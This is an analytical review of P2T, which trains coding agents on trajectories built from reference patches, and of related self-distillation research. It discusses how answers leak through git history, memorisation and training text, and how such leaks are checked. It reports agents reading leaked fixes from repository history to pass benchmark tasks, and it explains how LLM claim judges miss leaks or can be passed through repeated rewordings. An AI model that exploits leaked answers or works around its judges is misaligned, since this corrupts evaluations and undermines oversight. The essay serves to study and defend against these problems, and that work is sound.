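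| 14B, GLM-5 | Verified | 34.8 | 36.6 | 42.8 |
| 14B, GLM-5 | Lite | 24.3 | 26.3 | 32.0 |

With all its data, P2T led by 7.0 to 10.8 points. With training sets of equal size, it led by 0.6 to 2.8 points, on average about a fifth of the full gain. The largest of these smaller leads is 14 issues out of 500. If two equally good students had different outcomes on 100 of those issues, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. P2T led in all eight equal-size comparisons, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the comparisons involve only four pairs of trained students.

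The paper presents P2T's lead in the size-matched comparison as evidence that its trajectories are individually better. But the random P2T sample also covers different tasks. Outcome filtering has data only for the roughly 30% of tasks that the blinded teacher solved, while probably more than half of the P2T sample comes from tasks the teacher didn't solve. The lead could come from better steps, harder tasks or both. A comparison restricted to tasks that both methods solved would separate these effects.

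Most of the gain appears only when P2T adds the rest of its data. According to the paper, P2T had about 1,800 trajectories, whereas outcome filtering would have kept roughly 630 at a 30% success rate. Having more data therefore explains a large part of the gain, but this is compatible with the answer having helped, because P2T used the answer to get the data.

Using more computation can also produce more data. Building P2T's dataset with the Qwen teacher took about 226 GPU-hours, and one pass of plain attempts took about 68. The researchers therefore ran four passes for outcome filtering, or about 272 GPU-hours, and kept the shortest successful attempt at each task. The 32-billion-parameter student trained on those attempts resolved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 50.4% when trained on all of P2T's data.

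That 43.2% is slightly above the 42.4% of size-matched P2T. At the smaller size, any improvement P2T makes to the quality of each trajectory therefore raises the score no more than three extra passes of blind attempts do. The extra passes added few new tasks, raising the share of all tasks solved at least once only from about 29% to 34.3%. This control covers one teacher, one student and one benchmark.

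P2T's trajectories are also about 14% shorter with GLM-5 as teacher, at 57 steps instead of 66.3. The paper reports a 9.3% drop, but 9.3 is the difference in steps. The share of file views that repeated earlier ones fell from 6.7% to 4.7%. The trained students also cost less to run. With the Qwen teacher, the 32-billion-parameter student cost \$0.78 per issue instead of \$0.92.

Choosing the shortest segments explains little of the gain in accuracy. When the researchers picked at random among equally effective segments instead, that student's score fell only from 50.4% to 48.8%. Removing the check on the curator's rewritten steps lowered the score by 7.2 points, so the graph doesn't produce the full gain without that check. Contamination of SWE-bench Verified may inflate all of these scores, but it is less likely to explain gaps between students that started from the same model.

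### Showing the graph to a blinded solver

The researchers tested whether the process graph contains useful information by revealing it in stages to the model that had served as teacher. The model attempted each of the 1,800 tasks once per stage and never saw the patch itself.

| Shown at the start of the attempt | Qwen3-Coder-480B | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Issue only | 29% | 35% |
| Facts added | 65% | 61% |
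| Script that reproduces the bug added | 84% | 89% |
| Analysis of the cause added | 86% | 90% |
| Plan for the fix added | 94% | 97% |

The last row is unsurprising, because the plan describes the fix in words. In the second row, facts about the unfixed code, which any developer could have looked up, roughly doubled the success rate. Much of the difficulty of these tasks evidently lies in finding out how the existing code works, which a student can do with its own tools.

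Still, this experiment measures how well a model solves a task when given the graph, not what a student learns from trajectories built with it. It also lacks a control in which the solver is given facts about a different bug in the same repository. Those facts might help simply by familiarising the solver with the code.

A second study hid the graph from the models and measured each attempt's coverage, meaning how many of the graph's nodes it established. In the fifth of tasks with the lowest coverage, 10% of the Qwen model's attempts and 19% of GLM-5's passed. In the fifth with the highest coverage, 53% and 66% passed. The correlation between coverage and success was about 0.36, so coverage accounts for about 13% of the variation in success.

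Since these solvers saw nothing extra, a change of prompt can't explain the pattern. Task difficulty could explain it, because when a bug is easy, the facts are easier to find and the code is easier to fix. The count also includes milestones such as the plan, so an attempt that reaches the right plan raises its coverage and is already close to success. Comparing several attempts at the same task would at least remove the effect of difficulty.

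### Replacing the solution in mathematics

Researchers studying self-distillation have run the control that P2T lacks, in which the teacher gets the wrong answer or none. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) kept the training problems the same and showed the teacher copy of the model either the full solution, only the correct final answer, or a different problem with its solution. They trained five models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using student attempts of at most 256 or 1,024 tokens. The scores are average percentages on four mathematics competitions.

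| Teacher's extra context | 256-token attempts | 1,024-token attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Full solution | 50.5 | 48.6 |
| Solution to an unrelated problem | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| Correct answer only | 45.9 | 44.6 |

Students did better when the teacher was given the solution to an unrelated problem than when it was given the correct answer. With longer attempts, the unrelated solution worked as well as the correct solution. But the prompts also differed in format. The unrelated solution came before the problem, like a worked example, while the other prompts labeled the added information as a reference solution or a verified answer. Li and colleagues therefore treat each result as the effect of the whole prompt.

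A tighter comparison kept the answer-only prompt and changed only the number in it. For 3,200 problems with whole-number answers, one version replaced each answer $n$ with $10n+1$, so that 42 became 421. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 42.2% with these wrong answers and 39.9% with the correct ones, up from 34.0% before training. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 58.9% with the wrong answers and 57.4% with the correct ones, both below its starting score of 63.5%. Li and colleagues caution that each result comes from a single training run, and that a rule like $10n+1$ still encodes the original answer. However, the teacher's weights never changed, so it could not learn the rule during training.

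Training with a teacher that gets no extra context is a useful comparison only if the teacher and student differ in some other way. If the teacher is a copy of the student and reads the same prompt in the same mode, its probabilities are identical to the student's and there is nothing to learn. In many experiments, the teacher uses long reasoning and the student answers directly. Li and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models this way and tested them with long reasoning on. The average score rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teacher saw the solution and to 55.4% when it didn't, so about 70% of the gain needed no privileged information.

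### The same answer, explained six ways

In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model learns more from a fuller explanation. They built a set of 5,319 math problems, each with six references that give the same final answer but different amounts of reasoning. The shortest reference is just the answer, and the longest is the complete reasoning trace from which they drew or condensed most of the others.

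Their teacher used long reasoning to score direct answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter student. They then tested the student with long reasoning turned on. Before training, the student scored 80.2% on 384 test problems from the same set. The table shows how many points it gained on those problems after 100 training steps, and on 90 competition problems after 50.

| What the teacher read | Average length in tokens | Gain, same set | Gain, competitions |
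|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Another problem's answer | 13 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| Correct answer | 13 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Central method | 76 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Ordered steps | 284 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Polished solution | 526 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Complete reasoning trace | 4,916 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Training with a teacher that read nothing extra produced more than half of the best gain on the same set and most of the best gain on the competitions. Longer references didn't reliably help. The evidence of a benefit is strongest for the polished solution, which scored 1.3 points higher on the same set than the run without a reference (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but that difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the six references tested.

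The content of the teacher's reference still appears to matter. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the polished solution or the ordered steps with a reference of equal length for a different problem, accuracy fell by about two points, to roughly the level of training without a reference or slightly below. In a second model, SmolLM3 with 3 billion parameters, training with the complete trace scored 2.0 points higher than training without a reference at step 50. By step 100 all the SmolLM3 students had fallen below their starting score, but the one trained with the trace had lost 2.2 points and the one trained without it 5.3.

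How the student answered mattered more than any reference. With the same teacher and references, the Qwen student's average score after 50 steps was 76.0% when it wrote its training attempts with long reasoning on, compared with 83.6% with it off. Training scored only the first 1,024 tokens of these longer attempts, so the reasoning mode may not be the whole cause.

### A solution that helps the teacher but not the student

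*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) tested three Qwen3 models as teachers on problems they had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. New attempts succeeded at most 3% of the time without help, at most 2% with the solution to a different problem, and 41% to 64% with the correct worked solution. Seeing the correct solution also raised the teachers' success rate in recovering from a student's mistake by 22.5 to 26 percentage points.

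But the same models were often better teachers when they hadn't seen the solution. Qiu and Agarwal trained students to answer directly under a teacher that used long reasoning. After 100 steps, the 4-billion-parameter student scored 15.2 points higher if its teacher had seen only the problem than if its teacher had also seen the solution. The 8-billion-parameter student scored 8.6 points higher. The smallest student showed no clear difference. When the students used long reasoning during the test, the differences were small and mixed.

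One reason may be that a model can use a solution without understanding what the student did wrong. When asked whether a partial attempt was correct so far, the teachers with the solution caught only 13% to 26% of the attempts that contained an error. They could use the solution to continue correctly from a mistake without finding it, but scoring a student's tokens depends on recognizing mistakes.

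### Why both sets of results can hold

Removing the answer affects P2T and self-distillation differently. A self-distillation teacher without the solution still scores every token of every attempt, so the student has as much training data as before. P2T without the patch has no graph to guide it, and a teacher that can't see the patch produces no passing trajectory for about two thirds of the tasks. The patch can therefore help P2T by yielding passing trajectories for more tasks, even if it doesn't make each step much better. The small leads in size-matched comparisons fit this explanation.

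The two methods also pass the information to the student differently. In P2T, the information is useful because it helps the teacher solve the task, and the student learns from the resulting trajectory. When a fact from the graph influences an action, the tool output then shows that fact, and the student sees the output before the next step. In self-distillation, the solution changes only the probabilities of the next words, and the student may see no reason to prefer the words that the solution makes more likely.

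The students may also have differed in what they still had to learn. Zhang and colleagues found the largest gains on problems that their student never solved when answering directly but already solved 62% of the time with long reasoning. They suggest that training gave the student better access to an ability it already had, which doesn't require showing it a solution. P2T's students had to learn to work through a repository over dozens of steps, and the supply of good examples may have limited them more. This point is an inference, because none of the three self-distillation studies trained an agent to work in a repository.

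### The missing control for coding agents

None of P2T's experiments separates the effect of the correct graph from the effect of the procedure around it. Even with a useless graph, P2T would search among several candidates and favour the short ones. *SPROUT* leaves a similar question open. It trained a 27-billion-parameter model on attempts restarted from saved points. Test feedback was used to decide where to restart and, if the initial attempts had all failed, what to do first.

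| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% |

SPROUT's lead over GRPO is large, partly because GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. But SPROUT benefits from both restarting and the tests, so the comparison doesn't show how much the tests contributed. Restarting saves earlier work even without them. SWE-Trail's run without history is closer to the control needed, though it removed a record of earlier attempts rather than the answer.

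The decisive experiment for P2T would be to build the graph from a wrong patch. The blinded agent's backend fix for the moto bug would be a good choice, since it was plausible but mistaken. The proposer and critic could work backwards from that patch as they did from the real one, with every later step unchanged, including the final tests. In a second version, the proposer could build a graph from only the issue and the repository, to measure how much careful planning achieves without any patch.

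Each version would need two comparisons. Training on all the passing trajectories would show how much the correct patch contributes overall, including access to hard tasks. Given the disclosure study, a wrong patch would probably give access to fewer of them. Training on one trajectory per task, using only tasks that every version had solved, would show whether the correct patch also makes the steps better. If students then did equally well with the wrong graph, any improvement in the steps would come from the search and the checks. The size-matched leads suggest a difference of only a point or two, so the experiment would need several training runs per version and more than 500 test issues.

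## Where leaks come from and how they are found

We would learn little from a wrong-patch experiment if the blinded agent had already seen the real fix. Even if the prompt omits the patch, the fix may still be stored in the sandbox, or the model may have memorized it during pretraining. When a method shows the answer to some model, the training text may contain traces of it, and the student may also learn things from that text that nobody can see in it. Each of these leaks needs a different check.

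### Fixes left in the repository

Most projects track their code with Git, which keeps every saved version, called a commit, in a database inside the project's folder. The files that a developer edits, called the working tree, are a copy of one version from that database. To prepare a task, a trainer resets the working tree to the commit just before the fix. This changes the visible files but not the database, so later commits, including the fix and the hidden tests, may still be on the agent's disk.

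An agent can come across a leaked fix during ordinary work, since developers often read a project's history to learn why the code looks as it does. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent working on bluemonday, a Go package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report presented the fault as a regression, meaning something that once worked had broken. The sandbox contained the project's full history, and the agent looked up the original fix there before editing anything.

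Two studies measured how much the later commits affect scores by removing them and running the same models again. One of them, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), tested SWE-bench Pro, whose public containers included these commits. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. GPT-5.4's fell by 3.32 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66, while other models' scores hardly changed. Opus 4.6 had opened the commit with the reference patch on 4.67% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 on 5.33%. GPT-5.4's drop was smaller than its share of such tasks, presumably because it could have solved some of them anyway. Opus 4.6's drop was larger than its share, so it may also have used information from other later commits, or some of the drop may be noise.

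*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found the same flaw in its containers for SWE-bench Multilingual. The code that built them removed later commits only for Python projects, and this benchmark has no Python projects. After the fix, none of eight models scored higher. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. Differences between training methods on these benchmarks are often smaller, and SWE-Trail's lead over independent attempts was about two points. Such comparisons stay fair if all the students consult the history equally often, but training can change how often they do.

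In training data, outcome filtering makes the problem worse. Suppose 5% of a teacher's attempts copy the fix from the history and all of them pass, while 30% of the other attempts pass without copying. The copied fixes then make up 15% of the retained attempts. On tasks that the teacher can't solve by itself, every retained attempt is a copy. A check for ungrounded leaps won't find these attempts, because the fix really does appear in a tool output before the agent uses it. The student would learn to look in the history for the fix, but for a new bug that fix doesn't exist yet.

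*Sage-A1.5* (2026), the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's report on an agent model with 35 billion parameters, describes a fuller set of safeguards. Before each attempt, the system deletes the database objects that contain the reference fix or the hidden tests. It restores them after the agent exits, because the grader takes the tests from the commit with the fix. All network traffic from the sandbox passes through a proxy, and the system blocks access while the agent works by redirecting the proxy's address to a closed port. Network access is restored for grading, a separate stage that may need to install packages. The laboratory applies these controls during data collection, evaluation and training.

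Blocking the network is necessary because a public fix is also on the web. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* warns that it is not enough to block only the network or only remove the fix from the repository history. Its default setup replaces the entire history with one that contains only the buggy version. This is simpler than deleting selected objects, but it also removes older commits, which are not privileged information because an agent would have them in real use.

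*Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead restricts the agent's tools, forbidding web access and the commands that display the commit history. Where it can't disable those commands, it searches the record of each run afterwards and counts any successful run that used them as a failure. However, a list of forbidden commands covers only those someone thought to include, and the search can't distinguish an agent that read an old commit from one that read the fix.

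*Sage-A1.5* audits trajectories for evidence that content from the reference solution reached the agent. A network command alone doesn't count as a leak, since agents also use such commands to install packages or test a connection. The laboratory stores each verdict with the trajectory and uses it when selecting training data. It also trains on some attempts that failed the tests, and these must pass the leakage check too. Tool outputs are better evidence of a leak than the agent's edit, because a correct one-line fix will often match the reference patch even without a leak. Sandbox builders also have to check for copies of the fix in other forms, such as a newer release of the same library among the installed packages.

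### Fixes the teacher remembers

Cleaning the sandbox does not remove what the teacher learned in pretraining. Many of the fixes in these datasets had been public for years before the teacher's developers collected its training text.

The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about the benchmark's tasks. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to vary its questions. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the answer contained. In the cases it rated as strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

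All three models reproduced the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the new condition in a Django fix after seeing one phrase from the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a code comment that another fix had deleted. Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for checking usernames from only a task's ID. OpenAI published examples but no rate, so we don't know how many of the 500 tasks each model has memorized.

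A remembered detail can determine whether an attempt passes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included a note that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1. A blinded teacher that doesn't remember the name would rarely guess it, but one that does can pass every time, so outcome filtering keeps many more of these unexplained names.

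Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, tested a weaker kind of memory by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only the text of an issue, with no code or list of files, and asking which files the fix would change. They compared SWE-bench Verified with two other collections of issues from popular Python projects. The table shows the percentage of issues for which each model named the right files, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

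| Issues | All changed files | At least one changed file |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0 / 63.2 | 72.8 / 71.0 |
| BeetleBox | 12.2 / 12.0 | 43.0 / 44.6 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4 / 19.3 | 34.9 / 38.5 |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0 / 8.0 | 34.0 / 30.0 |

Prathifkumar and colleagues conclude that the benchmark was probably in the models' training data. The middle column overstates the evidence for this, because fixes in the other collections probably change more files. On Verified, a model that named one correct file had usually named them all, but on BeetleBox it usually hadn't. If naming one correct file counts as success, the models do 1.6 to 2.4 times as well on Verified as elsewhere, instead of three to eight times. When the models also received a list of the repository's files, the gap between Verified and the January set disappeared on this measure, with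 scores of 83.6% and 82.4% on Verified and 87.2% and 81.7% on the January set.

The models may therefore have memorized the layout of famous projects such as Django but not particular fixes. That would still affect training data, because a large teacher model that has memorized where Django keeps its validators can open the right file without searching, and a smaller student model may learn to skip the search without learning where the files are.

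A "blinded" teacher doesn't have the answer in its context, but it may still have memorized the answer during training. The upper bound on leakage through selection doesn't cover anything the teacher remembers.

Neither study tested SWE-Gym, but its tasks also come from public Python projects. The P2T experiments suggest an upper limit on the problem in SWE-Gym. Without seeing the answer, the two teachers failed on about two thirds of the tasks, so they can't have memorized the complete fix in a usable form for most of them, though they may still have memorized which file to open.

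To check whether the teacher has memorised a fix, a trainer can prompt it about the fix before showing it the repository, and set the task aside if the response includes details that aren't in the issue. This will miss some memorised fixes, since a model may fail to reproduce a fix but still recognise it when given the code. Using bugs that developers fixed after the teacher's training cutoff is safer.

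Scores on SWE-bench Verified need similar caution. OpenAI stopped reporting them because improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Reviewers also found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, did not consistently solve. Some of those tests require details that a solver could hardly know without having seen the fix.

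A contaminated benchmark can also understate the imitation gap in students trained with reference patches. Suppose a student has learned to edit without searching, and its base model remembers the right file for 60% of a benchmark's bugs. For all other bugs, including new ones, the student guesses among four equally likely files. It then picks the right file 70% of the time on the benchmark but only 25% of the time on new bugs. A student that searches finds the right file every time in both cases, so the benchmark would show a loss of 30 percentage points when the true loss is 75.

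In February 2026, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Its probe found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model produced a complete patch. But SWE-bench Pro's public containers held the later commits, so a fair test needs both a cleaned sandbox and tasks the model doesn't remember.

### Traces in the training text

When a model with access to the answer helps to write a trajectory, the trainer has to inspect the text itself. The simplest method is a word filter. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* used ten terms, including "privileged information", "correct tool calls", "secret" and "hint". In one experiment, each occurrence lowered the model's reward by 0.1. This slightly reduced the share of training attempts containing such terms and made no noticeable difference to performance.

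The same list would work badly on code. One SWE-bench Verified task requires a tool to read Python's type hints, so a filter on "hints" could reject nearly every honest attempt at it. Finding no matches is also weak evidence that nothing leaked. IdeaAnchor showed that hidden material still had an influence after open references to it disappeared.

A program can also compare the trajectory with the patch. Let $G_n(\cdot)$ be the set of all runs of $n$ consecutive tokens in a text. If $y_t$ is the agent's response, $h_t$ everything visible before it and $p^\star$ the reference patch, one useful measure is

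$$\mathrm{Overlap}_n(y_t)=\frac{\big|\big(G_n(y_t)\cap G_n(p^\star)\big)\setminus G_n(h_t)\big|}{|G_n(p^\star)|}.$$

This measure is the share of the patch that appears in the response but not in anything the agent had already seen. It excludes text the agent has seen because patches often reuse existing code. In the moto fix, for example, neighbouring functions already call the helper, so an agent that has read them has good reason to copy the call. The measure would flag an error message that matches the patch word for word but appears nowhere in the issue or the code. It would also flag some solutions the agent reached on its own, since many short fixes have only one natural form.

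P2T checks that every name in a step has already appeared. This would catch an agent that searches for `_filters_from_querystring` without ever having seen the name, even if the surrounding text shows no sign of a leak. The rule needs exceptions for names the agent may reasonably invent, such as the name of a new test script.

All three checks can pass a step that has no basis. Suppose users complain that a program prints the wrong date on invoices. The agent has opened `invoice.py` and seen that it calls `load_settings` and then `format_date`, but it has read neither function. It then writes, "The date is wrong because `load_settings` returns the previous customer's time zone." The diagnosis is correct, and the reference patch fixes the bug by adding a customer ID to a key inside `load_settings`.

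The sentence contains no suspicious words or code copied from the patch, and the agent has seen the file and functions it mentions. But nothing visible to the agent shows what `load_settings` returns, and the fault could equally be in `format_date` or the server's clock. The agent should have opened `load_settings` before drawing its conclusion.

A model judge can catch this if it is instructed to find visible support for every claim, because it can read the sentence for its meaning. The table compares the four checks.

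| Check | What it finds | False alarms | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter | Open references to a hint or solution | Ordinary uses, such as "type hints" | The same leak in other words |
| Overlap with the patch | Copied code and messages | Short fixes with one natural form | Paraphrased conclusions |
| Names already seen | Files and functions the agent couldn't yet know | Names the agent may invent | Unsupported claims about familiar names |
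| Model judge | Claims without visible support | Sound inferences the judge doesn't follow | Reasonable choices guided by the answer |

The last cell describes a leak that no one could prove from a single trajectory. Suppose `invoice.py` calls six functions that look equally relevant, and the agent opens `load_settings` first, which is a sensible step. If a blinded agent opens it first one time in six and an agent with hidden guidance always does, the choice carries $\log_2 6 \approx 2.6$ bits of information about the answer.

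A trainer can detect this only by comparing many attempts, for example by measuring how soon guided and blinded attempts at the same tasks reach the files that the patch changes. A large difference is a warning but doesn't prove harm, since good demonstrations should also avoid dead ends. Whether it does harm depends on how the student handles new bugs.

### What the trained student retains

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* also applied its word list to the student's own attempts at customer service tasks. Over 300 training steps with Qwen3-8B, the share of attempts containing a listed term did not meaningfully increase in the student's evaluation attempts, though it rose in the attempts the teacher wrote for training. The teacher had the information in its prompt, and the student evidently didn't pick up the habit of mentioning it.

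This count covers only the ten terms. The filter would miss a student that cancelled an order before the customer had said which one, even though the student would be acting on something it couldn't know.

Other work studies membership inference, in which an outsider tests whether a student trained on a given example. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the test scores a randomly chosen training example higher than a randomly chosen example from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

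Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied students that learn from an informed teacher's scores. Their test starts from a problem and its reference answer, both of which the tester already has. The student writes eight attempts with both in view. The tester then computes how probable each token is under the student when it sees only the problem, and does the same with eight comparison models trained without that example. For a token $y$, the gap is

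$$d=\ln p_{\text{student}}(y)-\max_{k}\,\ln p_k(y),$$

where $p_k$ is the probability under comparison model $k$. A positive gap means that the student finds the token more likely than every comparison model does. The test averages the gaps over all tokens, after multiplying the negative ones by 0.04 so that they don't drown out the positive ones. In one mathematics experiment, only about 7% of tokens had a positive gap.

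The average AUROC was 0.875 across 15 students trained with a larger model as teacher, in mathematics, medicine and programming. Lu and colleagues also tested self-distillation, using a frozen copy of a 1.7-billion-parameter student as its informed teacher. The AUROC for this student rose from 0.594 after 25 training steps to 0.699 after 100, compared with a rise from 0.726 to 0.877 in a comparable run with a larger teacher. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of examples from outside the training set, the test identified 15% of the self-distilled student's training examples by step 100, and 45% for the student with the larger teacher.

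A simpler test, which checks whether the student has become more likely to recite the reference answers, would have missed nearly all of this. For a mathematics student with a larger teacher, the probability of the reference answer gave an AUROC of only 0.516, where 0.5 is chance.

In *OP-Print*, Li and Wang (2026) found a weaker signal in three self-distilled students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how much a student's token probabilities change when the solution is added to its prompt. Training should have reduced this change for the problems it used, so a small change suggests that the problem was used in training. Scoring each attempt by its largest change gave AUROCs of 0.587 to 0.611. When the tester could see only the output text, restarting the student from partial answers and comparing the continuations gave 0.554 to 0.575. Older methods scored close to chance. Li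 and Wang used no comparison models, which may be one reason their figures are lower than those in *Leaky Students*.

These results matter for privacy, for example if the reference answers are confidential medical notes. But they don't show that a student uses answers it can't see. The training examples differ from the outside ones in both problem and answer, so the signal could come from practice on the problem. To isolate the effect of the answer, one could train two students on the same problems, one with a teacher that reads the correct solutions and one with a teacher that reads unrelated solutions, and check whether the test gives different results for them.

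Even a clear signal from the answer would be evidence only about the problems used in training. A student that shows such a signal might still search carefully on a new bug, and another might draw conclusions too early on every new bug even though the test identified none of its training examples.

To find out whether a student leaps, a trainer has to watch it work on unfamiliar tasks. Using the four-file bug as a template, the trainer could plant the same fault in each of the four files in turn, keep the issue text unchanged, and record what the student reads before its first edit. A student that relies on evidence will make its first edits in whichever file has the fault, while one that has learned to leap will spread them over the files in the same way wherever the fault is.

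## Can a language-model critic guarantee that nothing has leaked?

Observing the student's behavior reveals a leak only after training. P2T tries to stop leaks earlier by having one language model inspect the graph and another inspect each step the curator rewrites. The evidence suggests that these checks remove a lot of bad data, but it doesn't guarantee that no leak remains.

### What a guarantee would say

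Let $H_t$ be everything visible to the agent before step $t$, $Y_t$ the response that comes next, and $P$ the reference patch. In the strictest sense, nothing has leaked if

$$\Pr(Y_t=y \mid H_t=h,\ P=p)\;=\;\Pr(Y_t=y \mid H_t=h)$$

for every response $y$, prefix $h$ and patch $p$. Another way to write this is $I(Y_t;P\mid H_t)=0$. Someone who already had the prefix could not predict the next step any better by reading the patch.

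In the four-file bug, the informed teacher's first edit breaks this condition by 2 bits, because the edit depends on the patch. Searching first satisfies the condition, because the agent would do the same whichever file contained the bug. Editing after the search also satisfies it, because by then the prefix shows which file to change.

A blinded agent's steps are automatically independent of the reference patch if its sandbox is clean and it doesn't remember the fix. The steps P2T's curator writes aren't independent of the patch and aren't meant to be. In the moto attempt, the curator looked at the neighbouring function because the graph pointed there, and a different patch would probably have led to a different step. P2T's claim judge therefore checks a weaker property, whether the prefix supports every claim in the step. A judge can check this by reading the prefix and the step, but the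 text may not show whether the patch influenced how the step was written.

### The same text from two processes

In the invoice example, a blinded agent opens `load_settings` first one time in six, and a guided one always does. The text is the same in both cases, so a judge that reads only the text cannot treat them differently. If half of all such attempts were guided, seeing this step would raise the probability that the agent was guided from 50% to 86%. A judge that rejected the step for that reason would also reject every blinded agent that happened to choose it.

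*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a simulated customer support desk. A program produced correct runs and then made copies with exactly one fault each. In four of the six fault types, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility, the final reply to the customer stayed the same. A judge that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. It gave both runs the same verdict in all 151 pairs.

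When the same model could read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all the faults of these four types and none of the 100 correct runs. The first judge had failed because its input didn't contain the fault. P2T's claim judge has a similar problem with leaks, because it never receives the curator's prompt.

The reason stated in a step is also weak evidence of what caused the step. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that language models comparing answers favoured those labelled as recent or as written by a human, but rarely mentioned the labels when they explained their choices. A curator's explanation that a neighbouring function "should reveal the standard pattern" may likewise be sensible without being the reason for the choice.

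### What P2T's checks achieve

The best evidence for the checks comes from an experiment in *From Patches to Trajectories* that removed the check on rewritten steps. The 32-billion-parameter student's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 50.4% to 43.2%, which erased two thirds of P2T's 10.8-point lead over outcome filtering. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 8.2 points, which would take it from 43.2% to 35.0%, slightly below the 36.0% it reached with outcome filtering on much less data.

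So a fallible critic can be very useful. But the experiment doesn't measure how many leaks the check caught. Removing the check also lets more of the curator's writing into the training data, which might do harm even where nothing leaked. A useful control would reject the same share of rewritten steps at random.

In the paper, one part of the check, a program that looks for unfamiliar names, rejected 13.4% of rewritten steps. The other part, the claim judge, also rejected 91% of those. The remaining 9%, about 1.2% of all rewritten steps, failed only the name check.

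Some of these may be false alarms. The program checks for command-line flags and numbers of three or more digits as well as names, so it could reject a harmless search that used a new flag. In the others, the judge may have overlooked a name that the agent had never seen, even though its instructions include this check. If all of these steps were oversights, the judge would have missed 9% of the leaks that are easiest to find. The paper doesn't report a human review of these steps, so we can't tell how many are false alarms.

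The 91% also isn't the judge's catch rate for leaks in general, because it covers only steps with an unfamiliar name, and a name is much easier to check than a conclusion. The paper doesn't report the judge's rejection rate for the 86.6% of steps that passed the name check or a human review of a sample the judge accepted, which together would be more informative.

### Where the checks can fail

P2T's graph critic apparently sees the patch, which may make the path to the fix seem too obvious to it. People have this hindsight bias, and language models may too. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a study in which learning the outcome shifted models' judgments about clinical timelines as hindsight bias would. The claim judge doesn't see the patch, so it avoids this bias but can't recognise when a plausible step matches the answer.

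Neither critic checks the other's decisions, because the graph critic reads graph nodes and the claim judge reads rewritten steps. If the graph critic wrongly accepts a node, the claim judge sees only the step the curator later builds from that node.

The curator and the claim judge also run on the same underlying model, so a claim that seems reasonable to one may seem reasonable to the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, which covered more models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Models used as graders overrated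 models weaker than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct.

Using a different model as judge should therefore help, but only partly. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a separate kind of model built for grading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap in errors directly, and notes that a judge adds most when it reads evidence the worker didn't use. P2T's judge, however, reads the same prefix as the curator. For a well-known project, both may also have memorized the fix, so a claim that the prefix doesn't support could look like common knowledge to the judge.

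Repeated attempts make a leak more likely to get past the judge. Suppose the judge accepts any one wording of a leaky claim 10% of the time. If the curator could try ten wordings, and the judge's mistakes were independent, at least one would pass 65% of the time. P2T forbids retries within a round, but the target fact can stay available in later rounds, where the curator may approach it from another step. With two rewrites per round, four rounds would allow eight attempts and, on the same assumptions, a 57% chance that at least one passes. The graph's proposer has even more freedom, since the critic explains each rejection and the proposer can respond over up to six rounds.

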